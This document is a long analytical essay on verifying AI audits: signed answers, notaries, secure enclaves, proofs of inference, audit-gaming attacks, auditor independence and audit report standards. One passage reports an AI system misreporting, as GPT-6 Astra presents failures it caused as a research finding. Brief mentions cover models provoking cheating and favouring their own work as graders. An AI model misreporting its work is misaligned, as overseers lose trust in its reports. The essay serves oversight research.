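An outsider can check every commitment, task and beacon value in the missing-file audit and still not know where the answers came from. Several methods tie an answer more closely to its source, and they differ mainly in who could still cheat.

| Method | What it can establish | Who could still cheat | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | The provider vouched for the text | The provider | Almost none |
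| Web-session notary | The text came from the provider's server | The provider, or a notary working with the auditor | None for the provider |
| Secure hardware | A particular program produced the text | The chip's maker, or anyone who breaks into the chip | Usually a few per cent |
| Re-execution | The model gives the same text when someone reruns it | Whoever reruns it | At most one more run |
| Cryptographic proof | The text follows from particular weights | Nobody, if the cryptography and software are sound | About 40 to 95 times the original run |

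### Signed answers

A provider could digitally sign every reply together with the prompt, the settings, the time and a fingerprint of the model. The auditor could then publish the signature and everything it covers, and outsiders could check the signature with the provider's public key. A signature takes a tiny fraction of a second to make and adds at most a few kilobytes.

An auditor can't forge or edit a reply that the provider has signed. The provider could also number its replies to the audit account, so that a missing reply 42 would show that a run had been discarded. But the provider can sign anything, including a different model's output. Of the 5% doubt discussed earlier, 2 percentage points were for invented or hand-picked answers. If signatures halved that part, the ceiling on the outsider's likelihood ratio would rise from 50 to 100.

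Signatures also allow some private checks that are otherwise impossible. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies claims that depend on an outside source of answers, called an oracle. In one example, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that the records support this without seeing them, but checking it means asking a doctor questions about the records. Chiesa and colleagues prove two theorems.

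- Without signatures, no method works for every claim of this kind. For at least one computation that consults a random oracle, any reliable way of proving the claim lets the verifier learn a secret that would satisfy the check. This holds even if the verifier may work much longer than the computation itself takes.
- If the oracle signs its answers, every such claim has a zero-knowledge proof that is efficient to make and quick to check. This assumes only that secure hash functions exist.

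The proof of the impossibility uses a table of random bits. Suppose it has ten columns and 1,024 rows, and the prover claims to know a row that is all zeros without saying which. The verifier can ask the oracle for any single bit. A cheat picks a row at random, say row 417, and sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if that row were all zeros. Only the bits in row 417 can expose the cheat. A verifier that reliably catches cheats must therefore look in the prover's row, so it must learn which row to check. With ten columns the verifier could read the whole table, but with 100 there are about 10^30 rows. Adding a second AI system to argue against the claim, a method known as debate, doesn't avoid the problem.

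When the oracle signs its answers, the prover can collect them. It then proves in zero knowledge that it has a validly signed record supporting the claim, so the verifier doesn't need to query the oracle.

An auditor could use this to keep its tasks and the model's answers secret from the public. The model would be the oracle, and the provider would sign its answers. The auditor could then prove that at least 275 of 300 signed answers to the committed tasks pass a fixed grading program. If people did the grading, they would have to sign their verdicts too.

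The impossibility theorem shows that no method covers every oracle, but it doesn't rule out private audits of models. A model with committed weights needn't be an oracle, because running it is an ordinary computation that a zero-knowledge proof can cover. Chiesa and colleagues note that in their positive theorem, the signer sees the questions and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine answers. In an audit, the signer would be the provider, which would see all the tasks meant to be secret and has the most reason to train on them.

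### Web-session notaries

If the provider won't sign anything, an auditor can have a notary witness the connection. TLSNotary's software does this by splitting the customer's end of a TLS session between the auditor and the notary.

1. The auditor and the notary set up the connection together, and each holds only a share of the session keys. The provider's server sees one ordinary customer.
2. They encrypt the request jointly. When the reply arrives, neither of them could have made its tag alone, so the auditor can't have invented the reply.
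3. The auditor chooses which parts to reveal, and hides things like its account password.
4. The notary signs a statement of what the server sent.

These joint calculations are slow. TLSNotary (2026) describes a proxy mode that is about ten times faster on real connections. The notary relays the encrypted traffic while the auditor holds the keys, and afterwards the auditor proves what the traffic contained. An auditor who could intercept the traffic between the notary and the server might still use those keys to fake a reply. An auditor willing to reveal the whole reply, as in most audits, could simply hand over a key, and the length of the reply would then hardly affect the work required.

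Outsiders have to trust that the notary is not working with the auditor, so a regulator would be a better notary than the auditor's business partner. The notary should also state how many sessions it witnessed, because an auditor could have five notarised and publish only the best. A notary can't tell which model produced the reply on the provider's side. But it doesn't need the provider's permission, so it is most useful for replies that the provider would rather not confirm.

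### Secure hardware

Some processors can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program they run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* explains how attestation works.

1. The processor sets aside a protected region of memory, called an enclave, and encrypts it so that even the machine's operating system can't read it.
2. The processor hashes the program and settings loaded into the enclave. The result is known as the measurement.
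3. The person checking sends a new random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and that number, with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. The person checking verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and confirms that the random number is theirs, which rules out an old report.

To cover an audit, the program in the enclave also puts hashes of the questions and answers into a signed record. A large language model needs more than one enclave. According to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics chip (GPU) to offer this protection, but an ordinary processor next to it handles the readable text and the weights, so the processor must be an enclave too.

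The measurement is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. If the weights are secret, outsiders learn the expected measurement from the provider or an auditor who has examined the model.

Cryptographers noticed early on that such devices undo deniability. In *On Tamper-Resistance from a Theoretical Viewpoint* (2009), Mateus and Vaudenay imagined a sealed device that runs one program faithfully and always displays that program's fingerprint next to its output. Suppose a verifier loads the device with the verifier's half of a zero-knowledge proof and only passes messages between it and the prover. Afterwards, the display shows anyone that the proof succeeded. In the story of the cave, this would be like sending in a sealed robot that tosses its own coin, so that nobody could tell Mick Ali the result in advance or cut the failures.

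The device also defeats proofs designed to convince only one person. Those proofs depend on Bob knowing his own secret key, but he could have the device create the key and never show it to him. He could then prove that he doesn't know it. A voter could sell a vote in the same way. Mateus and Vaudenay concluded that "the concept of sealing a device is in some sense incompatible with privacy".

Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019), in *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation*, built a working version for the messaging app Signal with Intel's SGX enclaves. Software on Bob's device attests to the messages it receives from Alice, and the resulting transcript convinces readers who don't trust Bob. Alice can't detect the recording. Gunn and colleagues also propose a defence. Bob's device first proves to Alice that the message keys exist outside the enclave, which means he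 could have forged her messages. This defence fails against someone who can install new hardware in his device.

Mateus and Vaudenay, like Gunn and colleagues, regarded this as a threat to privacy, but it is what an auditor needs. An auditor could put the whole questioning program in an enclave on its own computer, where it would draw tasks from the beacon, send them to the provider and log every reply. Outsiders would then know that the auditor had neither edited nor dropped any replies during that run. They would still need a public register of runs, because the auditor could run the program ten times and report only one run. Gunn and colleagues also mention benign uses, such as turning a car controller's shared-key tags into signatures that accident investigators can check.

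An enclave on the auditor's computer provides no evidence about the provider's model, so the model has to run in an enclave too. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running a safety benchmark and the model together inside secure hardware. This lets the provider keep its weights private from the auditor, and the auditor keep its test questions private from the provider. Users can later verify that they are talking to a model that passed. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. For large models on recent GPUs, the protection usually slows answers by a few per cent, far less than any cryptographic proof does.

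Physical attacks are the main weakness. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a technology firm's review, notes that NVIDIA's document on the H100 excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from its protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the data passing between a processor and its memory. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel machines, which would let an attacker sign false reports. Physical attacks matter more to an outsider worried about the provider than to a customer worried about hackers, because the provider may own the machines and can open them whenever it likes. An audit is therefore safer on hardware in a third party's building. Intel's reports are also signed with P-256, one of the elliptic curves that the recent discoveries in cryptography may have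 weakened.

### Running the model again

Anyone who has the weights can test a logged reply by running the model on the same prompt. With deterministic software and a published seed, the new reply should match the logged one exactly.

Without such software, rounding errors soon send two runs in different directions. The checker can get round this by following the logged reply. At each position, the checker gives the model the logged text so far, notes which token the model ranks first, and then continues from the *logged* token even if the model preferred another. A close call then causes one mismatch and doesn't alter everything after it. Suppose the reply was generated at temperature 0, and that the named model agrees with such a log at 98% of positions and a substitute at 90%. If 196 of 200 tokens agree, the likelihood ratio is

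(0.98 / 0.90)^196 × (0.02 / 0.10)^4 ≈ 28,000

in favour of the named model, if the positions are roughly independent. But five matching tokens give a ratio of only 1.5, so a reply like "The file is missing" is too short to identify a model.

This check is faster than writing the reply, because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. The server can also store fingerprints of the model's internal calculations for the checker to compare with its own. These fingerprints can take up as little as 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

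With an open-weight model, any outsider with enough hardware can do this. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the provider or someone it has given the weights to. Relying on two such parties is better than relying on one, because their results can be compared. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for settling disputes between two servers that claim different results. A referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the calculation to find the first step where the servers disagree, then recomputes that step. For a calculation with a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds. The procedure requires exact arithmetic and at least one honest server.

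A match shows that the model could have written the text, but the auditor may still have picked it from several replies.

### Proofs of the computation

A cryptographic proof lets outsiders check a reply without having the weights or trusting anyone who does.

1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding rules, so that each prompt and seed has exactly one correct reply.
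2. It publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. It runs the model and records the intermediate results.
4. It computes a proof that the reply follows from the prompt and the committed weights.
5. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment.

Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation because a random test exposes most errors. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that

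A × B = C, where A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8) and C = (19 22; 43 50)

with a semicolon between rows. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, multiplies B by them to get 23 and 31, and multiplies A by that result to get 85 and 193. Multiplying C by 1 and 3 also gives 85 and 193, so C passes. If the provider had written 23 in place of 22, C would have given 88 and failed. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the ordinary multiplication takes 125 billion small products and the test takes 75 million. If each random number comes from a billion possibilities, a wrong answer passes at most once in a billion tries. The provider must fix C before the random numbers appear, which the Fiat–Shamir method can ensure. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate tests of this sort.

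*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to test scores. It combined proofs of a model's outputs on a dataset into a certificate that anyone could check while the weights stayed secret. ZkAudit, also from 2024, covered computations on private training data as well as private models. Large language models remained difficult to cover. zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one reply from a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models.

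That is no longer true. In August, the Israeli start-up Attestable announced proofs for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Three mathematicians founded the company in 2025, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. noze quotes the company's technical post, which reports 53 tokens a second for a single text of 16,000 tokens, and less than 0.7 seconds to check a proof. The post calls these "alpha results". It didn't name the proof system, and at the time outsiders had nothing they could run to repeat the measurements.

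Two systems released in November are easier to examine. Anthropic published FlashProve, which hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, later put its use of computing resources at 70 to 95 times that of an ordinary run. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that uses 41 to 50 times the computing resources needed to run the same whole-number model, and compares it with FlashProve.

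| System | Model | Tokens per second on one GPU | Size of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 4 to 8 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion in use per token) | 111 | 19 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 141 MB |

The speeds aren't directly comparable because the GPUs, the lengths of text and what is being counted all differ. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a text of 1,024 tokens but certifies only the one token that follows it. A batch of 24 such texts takes nearly four minutes. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly.

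FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of each token, or whether someone has cut the reply short. "The file is missing, but sales rose 8%" could be cut to "The file is missing", and the proof would still be valid. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including where it ends. Sable also makes its random choices from a seed that depends on a number the customer supplies, so the provider can't rerun a task until it gets a flattering answer.

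Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights, however, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights. He therefore recommends the current version for open-weight models. A 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove, so 300 missing-file tasks of that length would cost about $19 and take one GPU just under eight hours. The proofs would fill about 42 gigabytes, and checking them would take an ordinary processor core an hour and a half.

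Both systems prove which answers came from a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most probable token as the ordinary model at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its versions of two related models score within two points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But an auditor can't assume that the two versions are equally likely to disclose that files are missing, and so should test the version that customers use.

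Methods that need less computation prove less. Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to all the intermediate results, then reveal a few along random paths from the reply back to the prompt. They check whole paths because the calculations of two different models often diverge only near the end, so a random spot check near the beginning would usually miss a substituted model. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments with the open-weight Llama-2-7B, the method detected models that behaved very differently, but a provider could cheat an audit with a slightly altered copy that differs only in being more honest about files. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves randomly chosen layers of the model, and was used on a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run.

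### A valid certificate for a bad model

Even a perfect proof of which model gave the answers can certify a bad model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes an attack in which every cryptographic check passes and the model scores over 99% on the audit data, but under 30% on fresh samples of the same kind.

In the main example, an insurer wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. It sees the audit cases before it commits to a model. It adds each case to its training data with the correct decision, along with near-copies labelled "deny". For a customer aged 40 with a valid claim for £2,000, the near-copies include customers aged 39.9 and 40.1, and claims for £1,999 and £2,001. A model trained on this data in the ordinary way answers the audit cases correctly and denies nearly everyone else. The insurer can prove that it trained the model honestly, because it manipulated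 only the data. If it adds extra copies of the audit cases, the training data also passes common statistical tests that compare it with the audit data.

The main experiments used decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. But the flaw doesn't depend on the kind of model, because the proofs show that a model did well on one fixed list that the provider knew. Six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable.

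The repair is to fix the order of events. The provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh samples, and the provider proves the score on those. If n is the number of samples and δ the margin allowed for chance, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most

2 × exp(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 samples, the chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than two percentage points is at most about 0.07%. Suppose a model is claimed to stay silent about at most 5% of missing files. The model passes if it is silent in at most 7% of the 10,000 tasks, and outsiders can then rely on a true rate of at most 9%. At Sable's prices, the proofs for 10,000 tasks of 4,096 tokens would cost $640 and occupy one GPU for nearly 11 days. The auditor needs new tasks for every audit.

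After the audit, the provider could still give customers a different model. To rule this out completely, it would have to prove every reply against the same commitment, at 40 to 95 times the usual computing cost. Random checks are cheaper. Suppose the provider signs each reply, and a beacon then selects one reply in 100 for proof. A provider that used another model for 5% of 10,000 requests would escape detection with a probability of

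(1 − 0.01 × 0.05)^10,000 ≈ 0.7%

If proving a reply takes 50 times as much computation as producing it, proving one reply in 100 adds about half to the total computation. The proofs should cover the standing instructions as well as the customer's messages. Even a customer who gets exactly the certified model has no assurance about kinds of task that the audit left out.

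## Taking the auditor's word

Cryptography can link a reply to a particular model, but it can't show that the auditor kept the questions secret or that the tasks resembled real work. Outsiders mostly depend for such points on what philosophers call testimony, which is learning something because somebody says so.

An outsider who believes an auditor relies on that person's honesty and competence, whereas one who recalculates a hash relies only on the text, no matter who supplied it. An auditor can testify to things that no transcript contains, such as the absence of other runs or an impression that a reply was evasive. But the outsider also takes on the auditor's mistakes. Blake Lemoine was sincere about LaMDA, and anyone who took his word for it accepted a conclusion that his leading questions had influenced.

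### Two views of trust

Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that most philosophers accept testimony as an important source of knowledge and disagree mainly about how and when people learn from it. People can learn some things only through testimony. University of Edinburgh's *Should you believe what you hear?* (2024) gives the example of distant historical events, and third parties are in much the same position with an audit of a model the provider has since retired.

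Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that trust needs independent support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require a hearer to have positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony is reliable, reasons that don't ultimately rest on testimony themselves, and no unanswered evidence that the speaker is wrong. Anti-reductionists think it is reasonable to trust a speaker unless something counts against them. C. A. J. Coady, an anti-reductionist, puts testimony in many respects on a par with perception, memory and deduction, according to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*. Hybrid views combine parts of both positions.

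Reductionism is the better guide for audits, because trusting speakers by default makes most sense when they gain little by misleading anyone. But its ban on reasons that rest on testimony is too strict. An outsider who looks up an auditor's past work will read other people's reports of it, and scientists also rely on each other's reports, as the reviewer of Shieber's paper pointed out. A workable standard is to look for support from people whose interests differ from the auditor's. Reductionists and anti-reductionists also agree about many real cases, since even an anti-reductionist has reason to hesitate on learning that the provider paid for the audit.

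### Better auditors and more auditors

In the likelihood-ratio formula, trust in the auditor determines s, the probability that somebody staged the record. The table applies the formula to twenty clean answers from each auditor, for an outsider who started at odds of 100 to 1 against the model.

| Auditors | Doubt about each | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 7.8 | 13 to 1 against |
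| One | 1% | 36 | 2.7 to 1 against |
| Two, with independent doubts | 5% | 61 | 1.6 to 1 against |
| Three, with independent doubts | 5% | 477 | 4.8 to 1 in favour |
| Two, with doubts correlated at 0.5 | 5% | 6.2 | 16 to 1 against |

A second independent auditor therefore helps more than cutting the doubt about the first from 5% to 1%, but the benefit depends on independence. In the last row, where the doubts are correlated, the chance that both records are staged is 2.6%, compared with 0.25% if the doubts were independent. With doubts this correlated, two auditors are slightly less convincing than one, because an honest audit is also less likely to produce forty perfect answers than twenty.

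Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling to show how quickly shared faults reduce the value of a panel. If n auditors' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, five auditors count as 5 / 3, or about 1.7, and no number of them counts as more than two. The paper cites a test in which nine language models from seven families acted as judges and carried only about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, even though most of the models came from different families.

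The formula describes how much an average of opinions varies, so it doesn't determine how often every auditor misses the same fault. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the paper's calculations, showed that this rate can differ widely for the same correlation. Suppose each of nine reviewers misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44. If there are some faults that every reviewer of a certain kind misses, about 4.6% of faults are missed by all nine. If faults merely vary in difficulty, that figure may be only 0.9%. Results from pairs of reviewers can't distinguish these cases, so doing so takes panels of at least three.

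### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead propose three grades from 0 to 3.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The operators review their own system | A second team has the same bosses | The provider hires and pays an outside firm | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
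| What do the auditor and the model share? | Model, instructions, tools and hosting | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | At most a cloud service | No AI components, and anyone can rerun the key checks |
| Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? | The model, which wrote its own account | The provider or operator, who keeps the logs | The provider, but only before the evidence enters a public log | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware or proof system |

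The second question matters when the auditor uses AI, because a person who repeats a check by hand shares none of those components with the model. If the provider withholds details of what its system contains, the grade on this question can't exceed 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require a named person, not an AI system, to sign the final opinion.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, a regulator's auditor who uses the provider's own model to read that model's account of itself gets 0, whatever powers the regulator has. The argument for using the lowest grade is that a cheat needs only one weakness to exploit. A captured auditor will approve any claim, an auditor with the model's blind spots will miss what the model misses, and altered evidence can support any conclusion.

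The rule assumes that a cheat can attack the weakest side, and that a 2 on one question gives about as much protection as a 2 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander admit that they require the scale to meet the second assumption but have not proved that it does. In their own model, an in-house team with different AI and attested records gets an overall 1, as does a regulator's auditor reading the provider's logs. On the kind of fault each handles worst, the in-house team catches 51.6% and the regulator's auditor catches none. Outsiders should therefore look at all three grades, which Ghanem and Al-Bander also want auditors to publish.

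These percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measured. The paper's headline figure is that an internal audit using the same family of model finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each AI reviewer misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, so the second reviewer catches 9.9% of what the first missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what it catches, which gives 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). Varying the two main assumptions within a plausible range gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Toeda could replicate the arithmetic because the code is public, but rerunning it would not measure how often real auditors and models miss the same faults.

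The experiments by Slater and colleagues give reason for caution about the second question. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 provoked more cheating from its own model than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Sharing a model may make an auditor worse at judging answers but better at guessing what will tempt the model to cheat.

### Witnesses in the room

An auditor can also invite other people to watch. Robert Boyle did this in the 1660s, when air pumps were so expensive and unreliable that few people could repeat his experiments with them. As the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Boyle had trials performed before gatherings at the Royal Society and named reputable witnesses, including Christopher Wren. He also published long accounts, with engravings and reports of failed trials, so that readers could picture the scene almost as if they had been there.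 Shapin and Schaffer call this "virtual witnessing". Boyle compared his witnesses to those in a murder trial, where one witness was not enough to convict but two could be.

His critic Thomas Hobbes objected that the Society's meetings were not really public, since its members decided who could attend. He also denied that the witnesses' agreement settled what they had seen, because they could all watch the same thing happen inside the glass and still be wrong that the pump had removed the air.

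Both objections apply to a witnessed audit. A witness to the missing-file test can count the runs, see that none disappears during the session, and compare the published log with the screen. But the witness can't tell which model wrote the replies, or detect leaked questions, an earlier session that went badly, or extra instructions that the provider has attached to the auditor's account.

Witnesses who bring their own tasks learn more. Suppose the auditor leaked all of its own questions, but a witness adds five new ones and the model admits the problem each time. Those five answers alone give the witness a ratio of 1.9^5, or about 25. Readers who weren't there can benefit too if the questions come from many people. Suppose twenty outsiders each type in one task, and a reader thinks each has a 5% chance of having leaked it. If the leaks are independent and a leaked task always gets an admission,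 twenty admissions give a ratio of about 149,000, compared with 7.8 when a single auditor might have leaked the whole list. Something could still affect all twenty answers at once. A 1% chance that the provider has connected the session to a better model lowers the ratio to 38.

Witnesses can also be careless or prejudiced. Shieber quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing suggested having each jury judge several times, sometimes with a real man in place of the machine, so that the jury couldn't keep answering "machine" without thinking. An auditor could similarly slip in a model already known to bluff and see whether the witnesses notice.

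### When judgement is the evidence

In the missing-file audit, a witness knows what a good answer looks like. For more complicated work, the finding may itself be an expert's judgement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has argued since February for tests that rely on such judgement. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, it proposes giving models tasks that people regularly do at work and judging the results, and it points out that safety testers already rate risks subjectively.

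*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the work by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two models averaged 65%, where 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

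In November, Epoch ran another round of tests on six models, including two newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

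Some of these judgements transfer better than others. In October, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as a finding about the models. Anyone with the files could count the empty answers and see the mistake. Epoch printed a cluttered chart by Fable 5.1 beside a clean one by its own designer. Readers can compare the two, though they may not share Epoch's taste. Readers have to trust the graders for an average score across all the tasks.

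Epoch's staff know what the work requires, but they are also judging systems that might replace them. Their conduct counts in their favour, because they began using Fable 5.1 to make basic charts once it was good enough. They also removed the chart task from the test, which is sensible for tracking what models still can't do but lowers the average. If all tasks counted equally, adding a twelfth task with a perfect score would raise the average from 65% to about 68%. Turing's precaution would help here too, if graders marked a mix of human and AI work without knowing which was which.

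### Auditors whom the provider pays

Ghanem and Al-Bander note that in most third-party audits of algorithms, the organisation being audited pays the auditor. Even an unpaid auditor may depend on the provider for access and hope to be invited back.

Such pressure weakens good news as evidence much more than bad news. Suppose an honest audit comes out clean 95% of the time for a good model and 10% of the time for a bad one. A clean report is then 9.5 times as likely for a good model as for a bad one. If a paid auditor turns half of all bad results into clean reports, a good model gets a clean report 97.5% of the time and a bad one 55% of the time, so the ratio drops to 1.8. But a bad report from this auditor is still 18 times as likely for a bad model as for a good one, the same as for an honest auditor. Apollo Research's warning that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour proved little is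 therefore more credible, because an outside tester that wanted to please OpenAI would not have volunteered it.

Epoch has had a conflict of this kind. In November 2024 it launched FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models, without saying that OpenAI had paid for the work. It disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. That April, Epoch published its own score of about 10% for the released version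 of o3, which shows that it was willing to publish a result its funder wouldn't have liked. The gap doesn't show that the first score was wrong, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested.

Changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the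 factories then cut their pollution. Payment alone may not explain the result, because the experiment changed several things at once, and measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model. Still, the experiment provides real evidence about auditors' incentives, unlike the 60% reporting rate in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model.

Contracts can also stop an auditor from correcting a provider's account of the audit. In January 2021 the recruitment company HireVue announced that an audit by the consultancy ORCAA had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that it covered only one narrow use and didn't support such a broad conclusion. He couldn't quote the report to prove his point because HireVue required readers to accept a confidentiality agreement before seeing it.

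Providers reply that they need some control over publication, to protect trade secrets and to fix dangerous faults before attackers learn of them. Those are good reasons to delay a report or remove details from it, but not to hide that an audit took place. If a provider can keep unfavourable audits entirely secret, it can commission several and release only a good one, which could mislead readers even if the auditor who signed it is honest.

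## What an audit report should contain

Readers can take a provider's payment or a confidentiality agreement into account only if they know about it. They would normally learn about it from the auditor's report, but most reports leave it out.

### What current reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside testers produced on leading AI systems between 2023 and 2025. They scored each report on three general principles and six specific features, giving 0 for no coverage, 1 for minimal and 2 for thorough.

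| Topic | What the auditor should explain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Justification (principle) | Why these methods suit the question | 1.10 |
| Assumptions (principle) | How the test is supposed to relate to real use | 0.56 |
| Limitations (principle) | What the findings do not cover | 1.30 |
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system, the purpose and when the findings expire | 1.25 |
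| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What the auditors could see, and their time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who selected and paid the auditors | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can send corrections | 1.10 |

The overall average score was 0.86. No report got full marks for access or integrity. Only three gave any information about integrity, and this was mostly about arrangements with the people whose scores were compared with the model's, not with the auditors. None stated when its findings would expire. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report gets a 2 for review if it states that nobody reviewed it and explains why.

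*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey from June, found similar gaps in published test scores. It collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models. Of the scores it compared, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. When a developer and an outside tester had both reported a score for the same model on the same test, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outside testers supplied 16.6% of them. Some of the results come from public leaderboards, so a setting that a developer gives only in a long document may count as missing. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and in about half of these their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold, though chance may explain some of the differences.

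Brundage and colleagues also found public reporting sparse and inconsistent. Some developers mention outside testers without naming them, so readers can't ask the testers what they did.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how much confidence the work supports, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Typical work | What it can detect | What it can miss |
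|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access to several versions and a little non-public information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between a company's documents and its practice |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Careless work and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample |
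| 3, high | Years, with access to all models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They estimate very roughly that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. The missing-file audit would not reach even level 1 if the auditor used an ordinary customer account, because the auditor would not have any non-public information.

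The level describes how sure the auditor can be. Outsiders may be less sure, since much of what persuades an auditor at level 2 is in internal documents and interviews that the public never sees. The same is true of embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work with access much like an employee's, usually in the company's offices. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the testing organisation METR carried out the first one in March. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of such evaluations. An auditor with this kind of access should therefore list the types of evidence that influenced the conclusion but do not appear in the report.

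### What each format adds

Staufer and colleagues turned their nine topics into a template, the audit card, which auditors can publish separately or include in a longer report. The card includes entries for who paid the auditors and what they could see, which fills the worst gap in current reports. It leaves the technical details of each kind of test to other checklists. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers can't confirm that the entries are true.

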